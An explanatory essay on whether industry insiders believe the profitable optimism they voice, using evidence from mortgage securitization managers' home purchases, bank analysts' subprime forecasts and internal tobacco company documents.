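# Do insiders believe the optimism they profit from? Evidence from housing, tobacco, oil and AI

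## What it means for an insider to believe a profitable claim

People who work in an industry often earn money, promotion or esteem by saying that its products are valuable or its risks are small. Economists, historians and courts have long asked whether such people believe what they say. The question arose over tobacco and lung cancer, oil and global warming, and the American mortgages behind the 2008 financial crisis, and it now arises over the companies that build advanced AI.

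In 1965 a tobacco executive could tell the public that nobody had proved cigarettes harmful, and in 2005 a Wall Street mortgage trader could tell a client that mortgage bonds were safe. Both claims were profitable and wrong. We cannot tell from the words alone whether either man believed his claim, since an honest man and a liar would have said the same thing. Such people may have believed the claim or known it was false, or the rewards of the job may have shaped what they came to believe.

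### Terms

An *insider* is someone whose job gives them information that outsiders lack about a product or market. For example, a trader who prices mortgage bonds can see how many borrowers have fallen behind on their payments, which a family looking for a house cannot see.

*Rewarded optimism* is a favourable claim about value or safety that brings the speaker money, status or job security. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, quote an example from August 2007, when American house prices were already falling. Joseph Cassano, of the insurer AIG's financial products business, told investors that he could not imagine a reasonable scenario in which the company lost a dollar on its mortgage deals. Such a remark helps the company and the speaker, whether or not he believes it.

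An insider has a *sincere belief* if he privately holds the favourable view and acts on it when his own interests are at stake. A financial adviser who puts his own retirement savings into the funds he sells to clients meets that standard, even if the funds are bad. An insider is in *knowing denial* if he privately accepts the bad news but says otherwise in public, like a banker who calls a security garbage in an e-mail to a colleague and then sells it as a sound investment.

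In *wilful blindness*, the insider avoids, forgets or explains away bad news, and so never forms the unwelcome belief. In *Groupthink*, the economist Roland Bénabou distinguishes avoiding the news before it arrives from denying it afterwards. He illustrates avoidance with research showing that far more investors check their portfolios online on days when the market is up than on days when it is down. Some people also avoid bad news by refusing HIV tests, even when the clinic guarantees anonymity. Fund managers show denial when they trade more boldly after a good year but do not become correspondingly cautious after a bad one.

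A *motivated belief* is one that a person holds partly because it is pleasant or useful to hold. Louise Story (2008) interviewed Brian Lin for the New York Times article *On Wall Street, Bonuses, Not Profits, Were Real*. Lin, who joined the mortgage desk of the investment bank Merrill Lynch in the summer of 2007, found traders across Wall Street reluctant to admit how much value their holdings had lost. "You want to pull for the market to do well because you're vested," he said.

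A motivated belief can be entirely sincere. A trader who wants the housing market to rise may also buy a house because he expects it to. His belief is motivated because he would have believed something else if he had been paid differently. Wilful blindness can produce such a belief, and in Bénabou's model of collective denial it can spread among colleagues.

### Securitization and the housing boom

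Securitization means pooling loans such as mortgages and selling investors claims on the pool's payments. Until the early 1970s American banks generally kept the mortgages they made until borrowers repaid them. By 1998 lenders were selling 64 per cent of new mortgages to large institutions that packaged them for investors, according to *Securitization and the Mortgage Crisis* (2010), a staff report for the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission.

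The packager divided each pool into slices, or tranches, that were paid in a fixed order. In the report's example, the safest tranche, rated AAA, makes up 92 per cent of the debt. An AA tranche makes up 3 per cent, a BBB tranche 4 per cent, and a residual tranche the last 1 per cent. Suppose that defaults cost the pool 4 per cent of its value. The first 1 per cent wipes out the residual tranche. The other 3 per cent falls on the BBB holders, who lose three quarters of their money, while the AA and AAA holders lose nothing.

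BBB tranches were hard to sell, so banks repackaged tranches from many pools as collateralized debt obligations, or CDOs. Rating agencies gave most of the CDOs their top grade too, reasoning that the underlying securities were unlikely to fail together, but the securities did so when house prices fell across the country.

Most people along this chain were paid by volume. The company that collected the monthly payments typically kept between 0.25 and 0.5 per cent a year. For the bankers who built the deals, "volume equaled fees equaled bonuses", according to *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report. Merrill Lynch took about $5 million for assembling one $500 million CDO in 2006. The think tank Brookings (2016) estimates that investment banks usually pay roughly half of their net revenue to staff. Bankers traditionally receive a share of what their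 own unit brings in. For 2006, according to Story, a Merrill analyst in their twenties with a $130,000 salary received a $250,000 bonus, a trader in their thirties with a $180,000 salary received a $5 million bonus, and Dow Kim, who oversaw the mortgage business, made $35 million in all. By the end of 2008 Merrill had lost three times its 2006 profit but had not taken the bonuses back.

Rising house prices made this look safe for years. Across 20 large metropolitan areas, prices doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30 per cent through 2011. In Los Angeles they rose by over 170 per cent, then fell by over 40 per cent. *Origins of the Crisis*, a history by the FDIC, the agency that insures American bank deposits, puts the national gain in 2005 at 14.2 per cent and the peak in July 2006. House prices had not fallen sharply nationwide since the Great Depression, and in June 2006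 Harvard's Joint Center for Housing Studies still thought sharp drops unlikely any time soon. A trader's wrong forecast is poor evidence of dishonesty, because people who weren't traders made the same one.

The fee system gives some support to the suspicion that insiders knowingly denied the risks. The FDIC describes a system in which each participant could profit in the short term and largely pass the risk of the mortgages to the next. But some of the biggest CDO arrangers, including Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS, trusted their own models, kept the tranches they thought safest, and suffered some of the greatest losses. That is hard to reconcile with a plan to sell other people assets known to be bad, at least at the level of the firm.

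### Inferring belief from private choices

A *revealed-belief test* infers what people believe from private choices that would hurt them if they were wrong, rather than from what they say. For example, a national brand of headache tablet costs more than the store's own version, and if the two are physically the same, the extra money buys nothing. *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?*, by Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues, found that pharmacists chose the national brand 9 per cent of the time, against 26 per cent for the average consumer.

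For a claim about house prices, the equivalent choice is buying a house. Cheng and colleagues conducted the best-known test of this kind, a study of securitization managers' own homes. They explain that a home is a large part of a household's wealth, so its owner has a strong incentive to get the decision right, and that the rewards of the job do not distort that decision. Shares in one's own employer are a less reliable measure of belief, because people also hold them out of loyalty.

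Buying a second home is better evidence of a banker's optimism about housing than failing to sell the first. A banker who expects a crash may stay in the family home because moving is expensive and nobody can predict exactly when the crash will come, but he can easily decline to buy a second home.

A single home purchase is weak evidence of what the buyer believed. Story reports that one Merrill executive bought a $5 million home and an oceanfront property soon after a promotion in 2006. He may have expected prices to rise, but he also earned more than $10 million that year and may have bought them because he could afford to. Researchers therefore need a *control group*, meaning similar people without the inside information or the reward. Cheng and colleagues used two. The first was stock analysts who did not cover housebuilders. They worked at similar firms and also received large bonuses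 in good years, so comparing insiders with them helps to separate beliefs about housing from the effect of a large bonus. The second was lawyers outside property law, who represented the wealthy public.

Researchers still need to rule out other motives, since people also buy houses for status or to live in. A banker who knew that his bonuses would soon stop should at least have bought a house that was modest for his current income, and if he wanted a home rather than an investment, he should have kept it for years. Researchers can check both. Hedging is harder to rule out because property records do not show whether the buyer also bet against housing, though such bets were costly and the markets for them were thin.

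However good the data, the test has two limits. First, the private choice has to bear on the same claim as the public statement. Buying a house in the suburbs reveals a trader's view of house prices, not of subprime loans (loans to borrowers with poor credit), and he could think his bonds were bad but his own street was safe. Second, the test can't show why an insider believed the claim. An insider who weighed the evidence and got it wrong buys the same house as one whose bonus swayed his judgment. Separating the two requires comparing people with different rewards.

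### What documents and departures add

Unlike a record of a home purchase, internal documents can show which risk the writer had in mind, how likely he thought it was, when he learned of it and whether he planned to hide it. After 2008, civil lawsuits uncovered e-mails in which people who worked on CDOs called mortgage securities garbage. But lawyers search for damaging messages and have no reason to publish dull ones, so court files are poor evidence of how common an opinion was. Careful people also avoid writing down their worst thoughts. Data on private choices cover everyone in the sample, including people who never wrote about the subject.

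Documents can also show a state of mind between knowledge and ignorance. Bénabou cites research on banks whose analysts understood fairly well how mortgage securities would fare if house prices fell, but thought such a fall very unlikely. This could have been an honest mistake in 2005, but they kept giving it very low odds after prices had begun to fall nationwide, which is harder to excuse.

How people behave after leaving a job is further evidence of what they believe, because they no longer profit from the claim. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2018), in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, studied more than 4,000 Canadian advisers and almost 500,000 clients. Critics suspect advisers of recommending expensive funds for the commission, but these advisers held much the same funds themselves. Their average yearly charges were 2.43 per cent, against 2.36 per cent for their clients,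 and both groups earned about 3 percentage points a year less than a fair return for the risk. Advisers might hold bad funds just to reassure clients, but those who left the industry kept buying the same sort of fund when they had no clients to reassure. Their habits also had not changed systematically since before they joined, which is evidence against the idea that commissions had taught them to believe. By contrast, Levitt and Syverson, whom Linnainmaa and colleagues cite, found that estate agents leave their own homes on the market for longer than their clients' homes and get higher prices for them.

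The three answers predict different things for each kind of evidence.

| Answer | Private choices | Private documents | After leaving the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| They believed it | Insiders run the same risks as the control group, or bigger ones | Private and public statements agree; writers give reasons for doubting bad news | Opinions and choices stay as they were |
| They knew better | Insiders avoid losses that the control group suffers | Writers accept the bad news and discuss what to say instead | Private choices stay as they were; the public reassurance stops, unless shares or fear of lawsuits keep it going |
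| Rewards shaped their belief | Insiders run the risks, above all those who gain most from the claim | Writers avoid the question, or describe the bad outcome and give it tiny odds | Optimism fades, though habit may preserve it |

The last column is the weakest guide, since people who leave an industry may have differed from their colleagues all along.

### Why the answer matters

In American securities law, sincerity can decide a case. When the pharmacy company Omnicare sold shares in 2005, it said it believed that its contracts with drug suppliers and healthcare providers were legal. The government later alleged that Omnicare had taken kickbacks, and investors sued. The Los Angeles Times (2015) reported that the Supreme Court held that a sincere statement of pure opinion is not an untrue statement of fact, even if the opinion proves wrong. The ABA Journal's *Misleading corporate statements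 of opinion can be basis for investor suits* describes a limit to this protection. Investors may take an opinion to imply something about how the speaker formed it, and he can mislead them by leaving out the facts about how he did so. The rule may therefore apply to some wilfully blind insiders who say "we believe" without having checked.

Whether insiders believe their own claims also affects how well pay reform works. Late in 2008 Morgan Stanley and UBS introduced terms that let them recover part of a bonus if the profits behind it turned out to be illusory. Such terms give a trader reason to stop if he knows his profits are illusory, but a trader who thinks they are real expects to keep the money and carries on. In a summary of their findings, Cheng, Raina and Xiong warn that paying executives in restricted shares, or giving shareholders more say over pay, may fail to prevent the next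 crisis for this reason. Linnainmaa and colleagues argue similarly that bans on commissions for financial advice, such as those in Australia and Britain, will help less than their supporters hope if many advisers would choose the same funds anyway.

If rewards shape belief, changing the rewards should still do some good, but more slowly, because it has to change what people believe or whom the industry attracts. Firms may not want either change. Cheng and colleagues note that an employer may prefer over-optimistic staff because they cost less to motivate. Bénabou proposes protecting dissent in advance, through devil's advocates or safeguards for whistle-blowers, because once bad news arrives, everyone in the organisation may prefer not to hear it.

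## The case that insiders believed: securitization managers bought houses before 2008

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission wrote in its final report that "alarm bells were clanging inside financial institutions" before the crash. A dissenting report replied that warning signs are most visible in hindsight. If the people who traded mortgage securities did see the warning signs, they could have protected their own money by selling their spare homes, or at least by not buying more. Cheng and colleagues checked whether 400 of them did so. They were testing the claim, which they call "full awareness", that securitization managers knew a crash in house prices was likely and imminent.

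### Whose homes the study covered

Cheng and colleagues took the managers' names from the registration list of the American Securitization Forum's 2006 conference, the industry's largest. Roughly 1,760 people registered for the conference, which opened at the end of January, about six months before national house prices peaked. The economists drew 613 names at random, oversampling 17 firms at the centre of the crisis, such as Lehman Brothers, AIG and the mortgage lender Countrywide. They dropped 94 people who handled other kinds of debt (such as credit card loans), 13 who were not mid-level managers, and 106 who lived abroad or whom they could not identify with certainty in public records.

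The remaining 400 worked at 176 firms, typically as vice presidents or managing directors. One headed the trading of non-prime mortgage products at Wells Fargo. Cheng and colleagues chose people at this level because they traded the tranches and had to understand their prices. Top executives rarely wrote the e-mails that called mortgage securities garbage, and they can know less than their traders. In the "London Whale" affair at JP Morgan in 2012, the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, realised relatively late how large a position traders had built up. Bank executives may still have known more about housing than their staff did, and their share sales help to test this.

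The economists searched a commercial database of deeds, tax assessments and mortgages for every home each manager owned between 2000 and 2010, including homes in the name of a spouse or a family trust. The database also covers people who have never owned property, which matters because a list of buyers would leave out anyone who was cautious enough not to buy.

The stock analysts in the first control group came from a pool of 2,978 who covered S&P 500 companies in 2006. They had chosen careers similar to the managers', so they probably had a similar willingness to take risks and similar worries about losing their jobs. The lawyers came from a national directory. Each was within five years of a manager's age and worked in an area where that manager owned property. The median ages of the three groups in 2011 were 45, 44 and 47.

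### Sales and purchases during the boom

Only people who own a home can sell one or buy a second, so Cheng and colleagues calculated a *transaction intensity*, which is the number of transactions of one kind in a year divided by the number of people who could have made one. For second homes, that group is everyone who owned a home at the start of the year or bought a first one during it. In 2005, 290 securitization managers were in this group, and they made 35 purchases of either a second home or a more expensive replacement. That is an intensity of 0.121, or about one purchase for every eight homeowners.

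The table shows the same calculation for all three groups in 2005. Cheng and colleagues report each group's number of homeowners and intensity, which together give its number of transactions.

| In 2005 | Managers | Stock analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeowners | 290 | 270 | 316 |
| Second homes and trade-ups bought | 35 | 19 | 26 |
| Purchases per homeowner | 0.121 | 0.070 | 0.082 |
| Homes sold and not replaced | 7 | 12 | 19 |
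| Sales per homeowner | 0.024 | 0.044 | 0.060 |

Selling before the crash is the most demanding test, and few managers sold. Between 2004 and 2006 they sold 27 homes without replacing them, while the analysts sold 36 and the lawyers sold 35. After adjusting for age and for whether people already owned several homes, the economists found that the managers sold slightly less than the analysts in each of the three years, though the differences were too small to mean much. The managers did not consistently sell more or less than the lawyers, and the only notable difference was in 2005, when the managers sold less.

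Whether the managers were cautious about buying is a fairer test, and they failed it too. Over the same three years, they bought 84 second homes or more expensive replacement homes, compared with 58 for the analysts and 62 for the lawyers.

The gap between managers and analysts is the study's strongest result. In 2005, after adjustment, managers made about seven more purchases per hundred homeowners than analysts did (0.068 per homeowner). The gap is significant at the 1 per cent level, meaning that if the two groups behaved alike, chance would produce a gap this large in fewer than one in a hundred samples. The adjusted gap is wider than the raw one because more of the analysts already owned several homes, and people with several homes buy more often.

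The comparison with the lawyers gives weaker results. The adjusted gap in 2005 was 0.037, not significant even at the 10 per cent level. The gap is significant at the 5 per cent level only when the economists pool 2004 and 2005 to get more transactions, and in 2006 it is close to zero.

This weakness matters less for the claim that the managers didn't know a crash was coming than for the claim that they were more optimistic than other people. If they had known, they should have bought less than others, and there is no sign that they did, whichever group we compare them with. To show that they were more optimistic, we need evidence that they bought more. They clearly bought more than the analysts, and probably more than the lawyers.

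A further check weakens even the comparison with analysts. Some banks may have paid better or attracted bolder people, so Cheng and colleagues compared 78 managers with 136 analysts who worked at the same 19 firms. The managers bought significantly more in 2002–03 and in 2006–07. In 2004–05, at the height of the boom, the gap was only 0.025 and not significant. With so few people, the result can easily change from one pair of years to the next, so any single year is weak evidence.

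### Profits, losses and incomes

Managers who bought heavily in 2005 could have recognised the bubble and planned to sell before prices fell, as investors sometimes do. To test for this, Cheng and colleagues compared what each person earned on their homes between 2000 and 2010 with what they would have earned if they had never traded after the start of 2000. They call the difference the performance index.

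Suppose a manager has a house worth $500,000 and $1 million in cash. If he keeps the cash and the house rises to $750,000, he ends with $1.75 million, a gain of about 17 per cent (ignoring interest on the cash). If he instead spends the cash on a second home in 2006, and it is worth $800,000 in 2010, he ends with $1.55 million, a gain of about 3 per cent. His performance index is the second gain minus the first, roughly minus 13 percentage points.

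On average, all three groups would have done better if they had not bought or sold homes. Trading lowered the managers' returns by 3.8 percentage points and those of the analysts and lawyers by 2.0 points each. After adjustment for age, the managers did 2.7 points worse than the analysts, which is significant at the 5 per cent level, and 1.8 points worse than the lawyers, which is not significant.

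These losses look small for the worst housing crash since the Depression because everyone in the calculation starts with enough cash to pay for all their later purchases. Housing made up only about a quarter of the managers' imaginary portfolios in 2000. When Cheng and colleagues halved that starting cash, the gap with the analysts doubled to 5.5 points, and the managers' loss between the end of 2006 and the end of 2010 grew from 7.4 to 17.5 per cent. Real buyers borrowed most of the price, so their losses on the money they put in could be larger still.

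There is reason for some caution about the finding that the managers did worse. In an April 2012 draft of the study, which covered 207 managers and measured performance from 2004, the economists found no significant difference between the managers and either control group. But neither version has any evidence that the managers did better, as full awareness would predict.

The last of the four tests is whether the managers bought homes that were modest for their current incomes, as they should have done if they expected their bonuses to stop. Cheng and colleagues estimated incomes by matching purchases with a federal dataset of mortgage applications, which records the income the lender relied on. The average manager who bought a home paid 3.2 times his income before the boom and 3.4 times in 2004–06. The ratio rose from 2.9 to 3.1 for the analysts and from 2.9 to 3.3 for the lawyers, and the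 differences between the groups are not significant.

This test is the least precise because it rests on 73 managers, 45 analysts and 46 lawyers who bought during the boom, and mortgage applications may leave out some kinds of pay, such as stock options. The managers' median ratio fell slightly, from 3.1 to 3.0. The test shows only that the managers did not visibly hold back.

### Which managers took the most risk

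If inside knowledge made people cautious, the managers who knew the most should have been the most careful. Cheng and colleagues tested this in three ways, and each result pointed in the opposite direction.

The first test compared New York with Southern California. New York house prices rose by over 110 per cent between 2000 and 2006 and then fell by over 20 per cent. The cycle in Los Angeles was more severe, so managers in Southern California had more reason to notice a bubble. In both regions, managers bought second homes or moved to more expensive homes more often than analysts did in 2004–05, but the gap was 0.055 purchases per homeowner in New York and 0.218 in Southern California. After adjustment, the difference between the two gaps is 0.113 and significant at the 5 per cent level. But the Californian comparison includes only 52 people, so a few purchases may account for much of the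 difference.

Cheng and colleagues also compared the 161 managers who worked for issuers, which created and sold the securities, with the 239 who worked for investors, which bought them. The issuers' managers were closest to the loans, so they were more likely to have seen trouble coming. Yet they lost 7.2 percentage points by trading their own homes, compared with 1.6 points for the investors' managers. The adjusted difference, 6 points, is significant at the 5 per cent level, but it gives more weight to wealthier people. When every home was given the same starting value, the difference shrank to 1.8 points and was no longer significant. The safest reading is that the issuers' managers did no better than the investors'.

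Cheng and colleagues ranked the listed firms by how their shares performed from July 2007 to December 2008. The worst third included Lehman Brothers and Countrywide, and the best third included Wells Fargo and the asset manager BlackRock. On average, managers whose firms suffered most from bad mortgage bets had also made bad bets with their own homes. Trading homes cost the 103 managers at the worst firms 7.7 points and the 77 at the best firms 1.3 points. This difference holds up better than the one between issuers and investors. With equal starting values, it is 6.7 points before adjustment and 4.8 after, which is still significant at the 10 per cent level.

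That is hard to explain if staff at the worst firms knew they were selling rubbish, but easier if a firm's shared view of housing influenced both its trades and its employees' private decisions. The pattern also fits the idea that rewards shape belief, which predicts that the people who gain most from a claim will take the most risk on it. But these comparisons cannot show whether optimistic firms made their staff optimistic or hired people who already were.

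### Other explanations for the purchases

A manager who expected prices to fall might still have bought a home to live in, or a beach house for his children to enjoy. To reduce this problem, Cheng and colleagues excluded first homes from their main test, since people tend to buy those when they marry or have children. In 2004–05 a manager's second home was 18 percentage points more likely than an analyst's to be a condominium, though it was no further away from his other property. The economists think managers may have bought some of these condominiums as investments to rent out.

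The managers sold more of their new homes than buyers who simply wanted somewhere to live would have. Between 2007 and 2009 they sold 30 of the 150 properties they had bought in 2004–06, while the analysts sold 11 of 116 and the lawyers 9 of 121.

In 2007 and 2008, when prices were falling but had further to go, managers sold homes somewhat more often than the control groups did. Employment histories that Cheng and colleagues looked up on LinkedIn suggest that this had more to do with job losses and departures than with foresight about prices. Among people who kept their jobs, managers made 0.073 sales a year per homeowner and analysts made 0.061, a trivial difference. Among people who lost or left a job, managers made 0.187 sales and analysts 0.071, a difference that is significant at the 5 per cent level.

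Inside knowledge should have led managers to sell whether or not they lost their jobs. The pattern suggests that they had overextended themselves financially because they expected their pay to last, and had to sell when it stopped. There were few sales, and LinkedIn profiles do not always show whether someone resigned or lost the job. Still, the analysts changed or lost jobs more often than the managers did in those two years (25 per cent a year against 20), so a higher rate of job loss cannot explain why the managers sold more.

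The bonuses are a more serious difficulty. The comparison with analysts was supposed to remove the effect of bonuses, but the managers' incomes grew faster. Cheng and colleagues report that the average income of managers who bought homes rose by 37 per cent, from $246,000 before the boom to $339,000 during it, while the analysts' average rose by 16 per cent, from $360,000 to $418,000. Some of the gap in purchases may therefore reflect faster income growth rather than optimism about housing.

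Comparing house prices with incomes gives a partial answer. The managers spent about the same multiple of their income on houses after their pay rose as before, so they seem to have expected the higher pay to last. Since their pay depended on housing, that expectation was itself a bet on housing. I would not rely on the data to show that managers were more optimistic about housing than analysts whose pay rose by the same amount. But managers who expected a crash could have kept their bonuses in the bank instead of buying second homes.

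The managers also did not leave more of the risk of a crash to their lenders than the analysts did. A buyer can do this by borrowing nearly the whole price, so that the bank bears most of the loss if the value collapses. The managers' typical loan stayed close to 80 per cent of the price throughout the period, much like the analysts', and they paid similar interest rates. A buyer who feared a crash would also prefer the American states where a lender can take the house of a borrower who stops paying but cannot easily pursue the borrower's other assets. The managers were no more likely than the analysts to buy in those states, and they did not withdraw significantly more money from their homes by refinancing.

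A few managers may have privately bet against housing, but such bets were a poor way to insure a home. A manager could have bet against housebuilders' shares, but those shares might not have fallen when his house lost value, and he could have run out of money if they rose first. Not buying the house would have been simpler. Hedging is therefore an implausible explanation for the behaviour of the whole group.

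### What the homes cannot show

The study rejects the idea that the typical manager was sure of an imminent crash, but it does not rule out milder doubts. A manager who put the chance of a crash at one in five might still have bought a house, and might also have sold securities to clients without mentioning that chance. The averages are also consistent with a minority of managers knowing that a crash was coming. In 2005 the 290 managers who owned homes made 35 purchases, so most of them bought nothing, and some of those may have been waiting for the crash.

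The sample comes from the registration list for an industry conference in January 2006, so it leaves out anyone who saw the danger and left the business in 2005. Those still in securitization near the peak may have been more optimistic than those who had left. This does not weaken the conclusion about the people who were still making the deals, but that conclusion does not necessarily apply to everyone who had ever worked in the industry.

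The most important gap in this evidence is that it concerns house prices rather than subprime loans. Cheng and colleagues concede that their study does not isolate what the managers, who were unlikely to be subprime borrowers themselves, thought of subprime mortgages. We also need evidence of what people in the industry expected to happen to subprime loans, and under what conditions.

### What bank analysts forecast

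In *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* (2009), Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues reviewed reports from 2004 to 2006 by mortgage analysts at JP Morgan, Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, UBS and Lehman Brothers. They wanted to know whether the industry had failed to see that house prices would fall, or had failed to see how badly subprime borrowers would cope if they did.

They put the distinction as an equation. If f stands for foreclosures, p for house prices and t for time, then

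df/dt = df/dp × dp/dt.

The growth in foreclosures equals their sensitivity to house prices multiplied by the change in house prices. If the analysts had underestimated the sensitivity, they would have misunderstood their own product, but if they had misjudged only the path of prices, they would have understood the product and been wrong about the economy.

The reports are evidence of the second mistake. In August 2005 one of the banks, which the paper does not name, described several scenarios for a typical pool of subprime mortgages made that year. In the worst, which it called a "meltdown", house prices fell by 5 per cent over the life of the deal and the pool lost 17 per cent of its value. By the time Gerardi and colleagues wrote, the market prices of such securities implied a loss of 18.3 per cent, close to the bank's estimate for a meltdown.

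But the bank gave the meltdown a probability of only 5 per cent. It gave a probability of 50 per cent to prices rising by 5 per cent, and 15 per cent to prices rising by 11 per cent. At a probability of 5 per cent, the meltdown's 17 per cent loss added only 0.85 percentage points to the pool's expected loss. If the bank had thought a meltdown as likely as not, it would have added 8.5 points, and the securities would have looked far less attractive. The bank called a 5 per cent fall in prices a meltdown, but house prices in 20 large American cities eventually fell by more than 30 per cent.

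Gerardi and colleagues found the same outlook among analysts, many of whom described how a crisis could happen but did not work out the numbers. They regarded the subprime market of 2005 as a success, with better borrowers and sounder lenders than in the 1990s. One bank described the typical subprime borrower as "Classic Middle America". Most analysts had good data and modern statistical methods, but the data included no period of falling house prices.

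Gerardi and colleagues built a model of foreclosures in Massachusetts using data from 2000 to 2004, when house prices there were rising fast, and then entered the price changes that followed. The model predicted about 85 per cent of the foreclosures by the end of 2007 among people who had bought homes with subprime loans in 2004, and just over 60 per cent of those among the 2005 buyers. So an analyst with the same data who had known how house prices would move could have foreseen most of these foreclosures. As far as the researchers could tell, few in the industry used this dataset, but the banks' reports suggest that the banks had reached similar conclusions about the effect of falling prices.

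The managers' home purchases are also some evidence of what they thought about subprime loans. A manager who understood these loans in 2005 would have known that they were safe as long as house prices held up and disastrous if prices fell, so his view of the loans depended on his view of house prices. If he had expected a national crash that would ruin subprime securities, it would have been odd for him to buy a second home.

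On their own, the reports are weaker evidence of sincerity than the managers' home purchases. Banks earned fees from selling mortgage securities, so an analyst who privately put the chance of a meltdown at 30 per cent had good reason to publish 5 per cent. But a bank that wanted to hide the danger would hardly have published a nearly correct estimate of what a meltdown would cost. If many traders had secretly expected a crash, some of them should have bought insurance on BBB tranches of subprime securities and driven up its price. Yet that price was flat throughout 2006 and began to rise only in early 2007, although house prices had started falling by the autumn of 2006.

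### Shared optimism or an inside job

Foote, Gerardi and Willen (2012), in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?*, turned this evidence into a general argument about the crisis. They think insiders and outsiders caught the same "bubble fever" and expected house prices to keep rising. They argue against what they call the inside job story, named after the documentary, which holds that brokers and bankers knew the loans would fail, hid this from borrowers and investors, and passed on the losses.

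Their best evidence is who lost money and who made it. Mortgage firms and banks had kept so much of the risk that their own losses nearly brought down the financial system in late 2008. The biggest winners were people like the hedge fund managers John Paulson and Michael Burry, who had little or no experience investing in mortgages. If foreseeing the crash had depended on inside knowledge, we would expect insiders to have made that money. A firm's losses don't show what each employee believed, since an employee could collect his bonus and leave the loss to the shareholders. But the managers' home purchases are evidence of their individual beliefs, because they bore those losses themselves.

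Foote and colleagues also argue that the loans did not look like traps when people made them. Among borrowers who lost their homes between 2007 and 2010, only 12 per cent were facing a higher payment when they first fell behind than when they took out the loan. This contradicts the popular account that lenders lured borrowers with low initial payments that later jumped. Risky loans also had a good record before house prices fell. More than 80 per cent of borrowers with poor credit scores who took out loans before 2006 had either repaid or avoided serious arrears two years later. An insider who looked at those figures in 2005 could honestly conclude that the loans worked, while overlooking how much the figures depended on rising prices, which let borrowers in trouble sell or refinance.

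If insiders did believe prices would rise, some popular remedies will disappoint. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires mortgage lenders to keep part of the risk of many of the loans they sell, to give them a reason to check those loans. Foote and colleagues argue that a lender who expects prices to rise will be willing to keep the risk. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on their paper, objects that the professionals' folly does not excuse the regulators. Most home buyers had no chance of forecasting prices well, and the comment questions whether they should have been betting several times their net worth on those prices. That is a fair point about policy, and the comment does not dispute that the professionals were wrong too.

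It is harder to explain why the insiders were so optimistic. Foote and colleagues attribute the crisis to "distorted beliefs rather than distorted incentives". Their evidence is better at showing that beliefs were distorted than at ruling out incentives as the cause, since people whose bonuses had swayed them would have bought the same houses and written the same forecasts. Cheng and colleagues are more careful and leave the cause open. They allow that bad incentives may distort beliefs, but also that someone who had rationally weighed all the available information might have missed the bubble.

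The 2012 draft also compared the managers with 81 property lawyers. These lawyers knew the housing market through their work but did not trade in it, so they had less reason to talk themselves into optimism. They did significantly better with their own homes between 2004 and 2010 than the managers did. In 2004 and 2005 they were also less likely than other lawyers to buy a first home. The economists took this as a sign that the crash was not simply unforeseeable bad luck, and that something had distorted the managers' view.

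The result is suggestive, but 81 people is a small sample, and lawyers who choose property law may differ from bankers in many ways other than pay. The published paper omits the comparison. To get a firmer answer, researchers would have to vary the reward themselves, which no study of the housing boom could do.

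## The case that insiders knew: tobacco companies and lung cancer

Nobody has traced the private bets of tobacco executives as Cheng and colleagues traced the homes of mortgage traders. The evidence of what the executives believed comes mostly from millions of pages of company files. Many of the people who wrote them accepted that smoking caused disease or that nicotine was addictive, while their employers told the public otherwise. It is less clear whether the people who made the public statements privately agreed with them.

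### How the files became public

The first big leak came from Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that worked for Brown and Williamson, the American subsidiary of British American Tobacco (BAT). According to The New York Review of Books, he was so outraged by what he read that he broke his confidentiality agreement and secretly copied several thousand pages. He sent copies to Stanton Glantz, an anti-smoking campaigner at the University of California, San Francisco, who eventually gave them to the university's library. Brown and Williamson sued to suppress the papers but lost, and the library put them on the internet.

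Lawsuits by American states forced the companies to release far more internal documents in the 1990s. In 2006 a federal judge ordered them to keep publishing such documents from American smoking cases for another 15 years, according to Tobacco Control Laws' case summary, *United States v. Philip Morris USA, et al*. The Department of Justice later announced in *Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds Settle with Justice Department* that the two companies, the largest in the industry, had agreed to pay $6.25 million to support the country's biggest online collection of tobacco documents.

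The collection is incomplete, and litigation affects which papers survive. The Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*, a history of the federal case, records that in 2004 the judge fined Philip Morris $2.75 million because eleven senior executives had broken an order to preserve documents.

### Public statements and private memos, 1954 to 1994

In December 1953 the presidents of five rival cigarette companies met to agree on a response to reports linking smoking with cancer. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* relates that John Hill, the head of a powerful public relations firm, convinced them that they would do better to support science than to shun it. The result was "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", an advertisement that ran in 448 newspapers in January 1954. Its 14 signatories told the public that there was no proof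 that smoking caused lung cancer, promised to pay for research, and added, "We believe the products we make are not injurious to health" (Frontline, *A Frank Statement*).

By then the companies had documented many known carcinogens in cigarette smoke, according to the Department of Justice's Supreme Court brief in *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*. That gave the company presidents a reason to worry, but smoke can contain a carcinogen in amounts too small to cause cancer. Five of the signatories represented tobacco growers or warehouses and probably had no research of their own. So although the advertisement is worded as a statement of belief, it is poor evidence of what any one signatory believed.

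A report from 1958 is better evidence, though it describes other people's beliefs rather than its writers' own. That spring, three scientists from the British tobacco industry, H. R. Bentley, D. G. I. Felton and W. W. Reid, spent about four weeks in the United States and Canada, where they met industry researchers and independent scientists. They reported to their colleagues at home that everyone they had met except Harry Greene, a pathologist at Yale, believed that smoking caused lung cancer. They counted smoking as a cause if it was a necessary step in any chain of events that led to cancer, so some of the people they met may have thought that smoking only helped another agent cause the disease.

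Bentley and his colleagues were writing for companies that sold cigarettes, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate. But their account is second-hand and describes mostly scientists, so it does not show what the company presidents thought.

In July 1963 Addison Yeaman, the general counsel of Brown and Williamson, wrote an internal memo about nicotine studies that BAT had commissioned. The Surgeon General, the US government's chief doctor, was about to publish a report on smoking, and Yeaman wanted to plan the company's response. "We are, then, in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug," he wrote. He also described the research committee promised in the Frank Statement as a public relations gesture.

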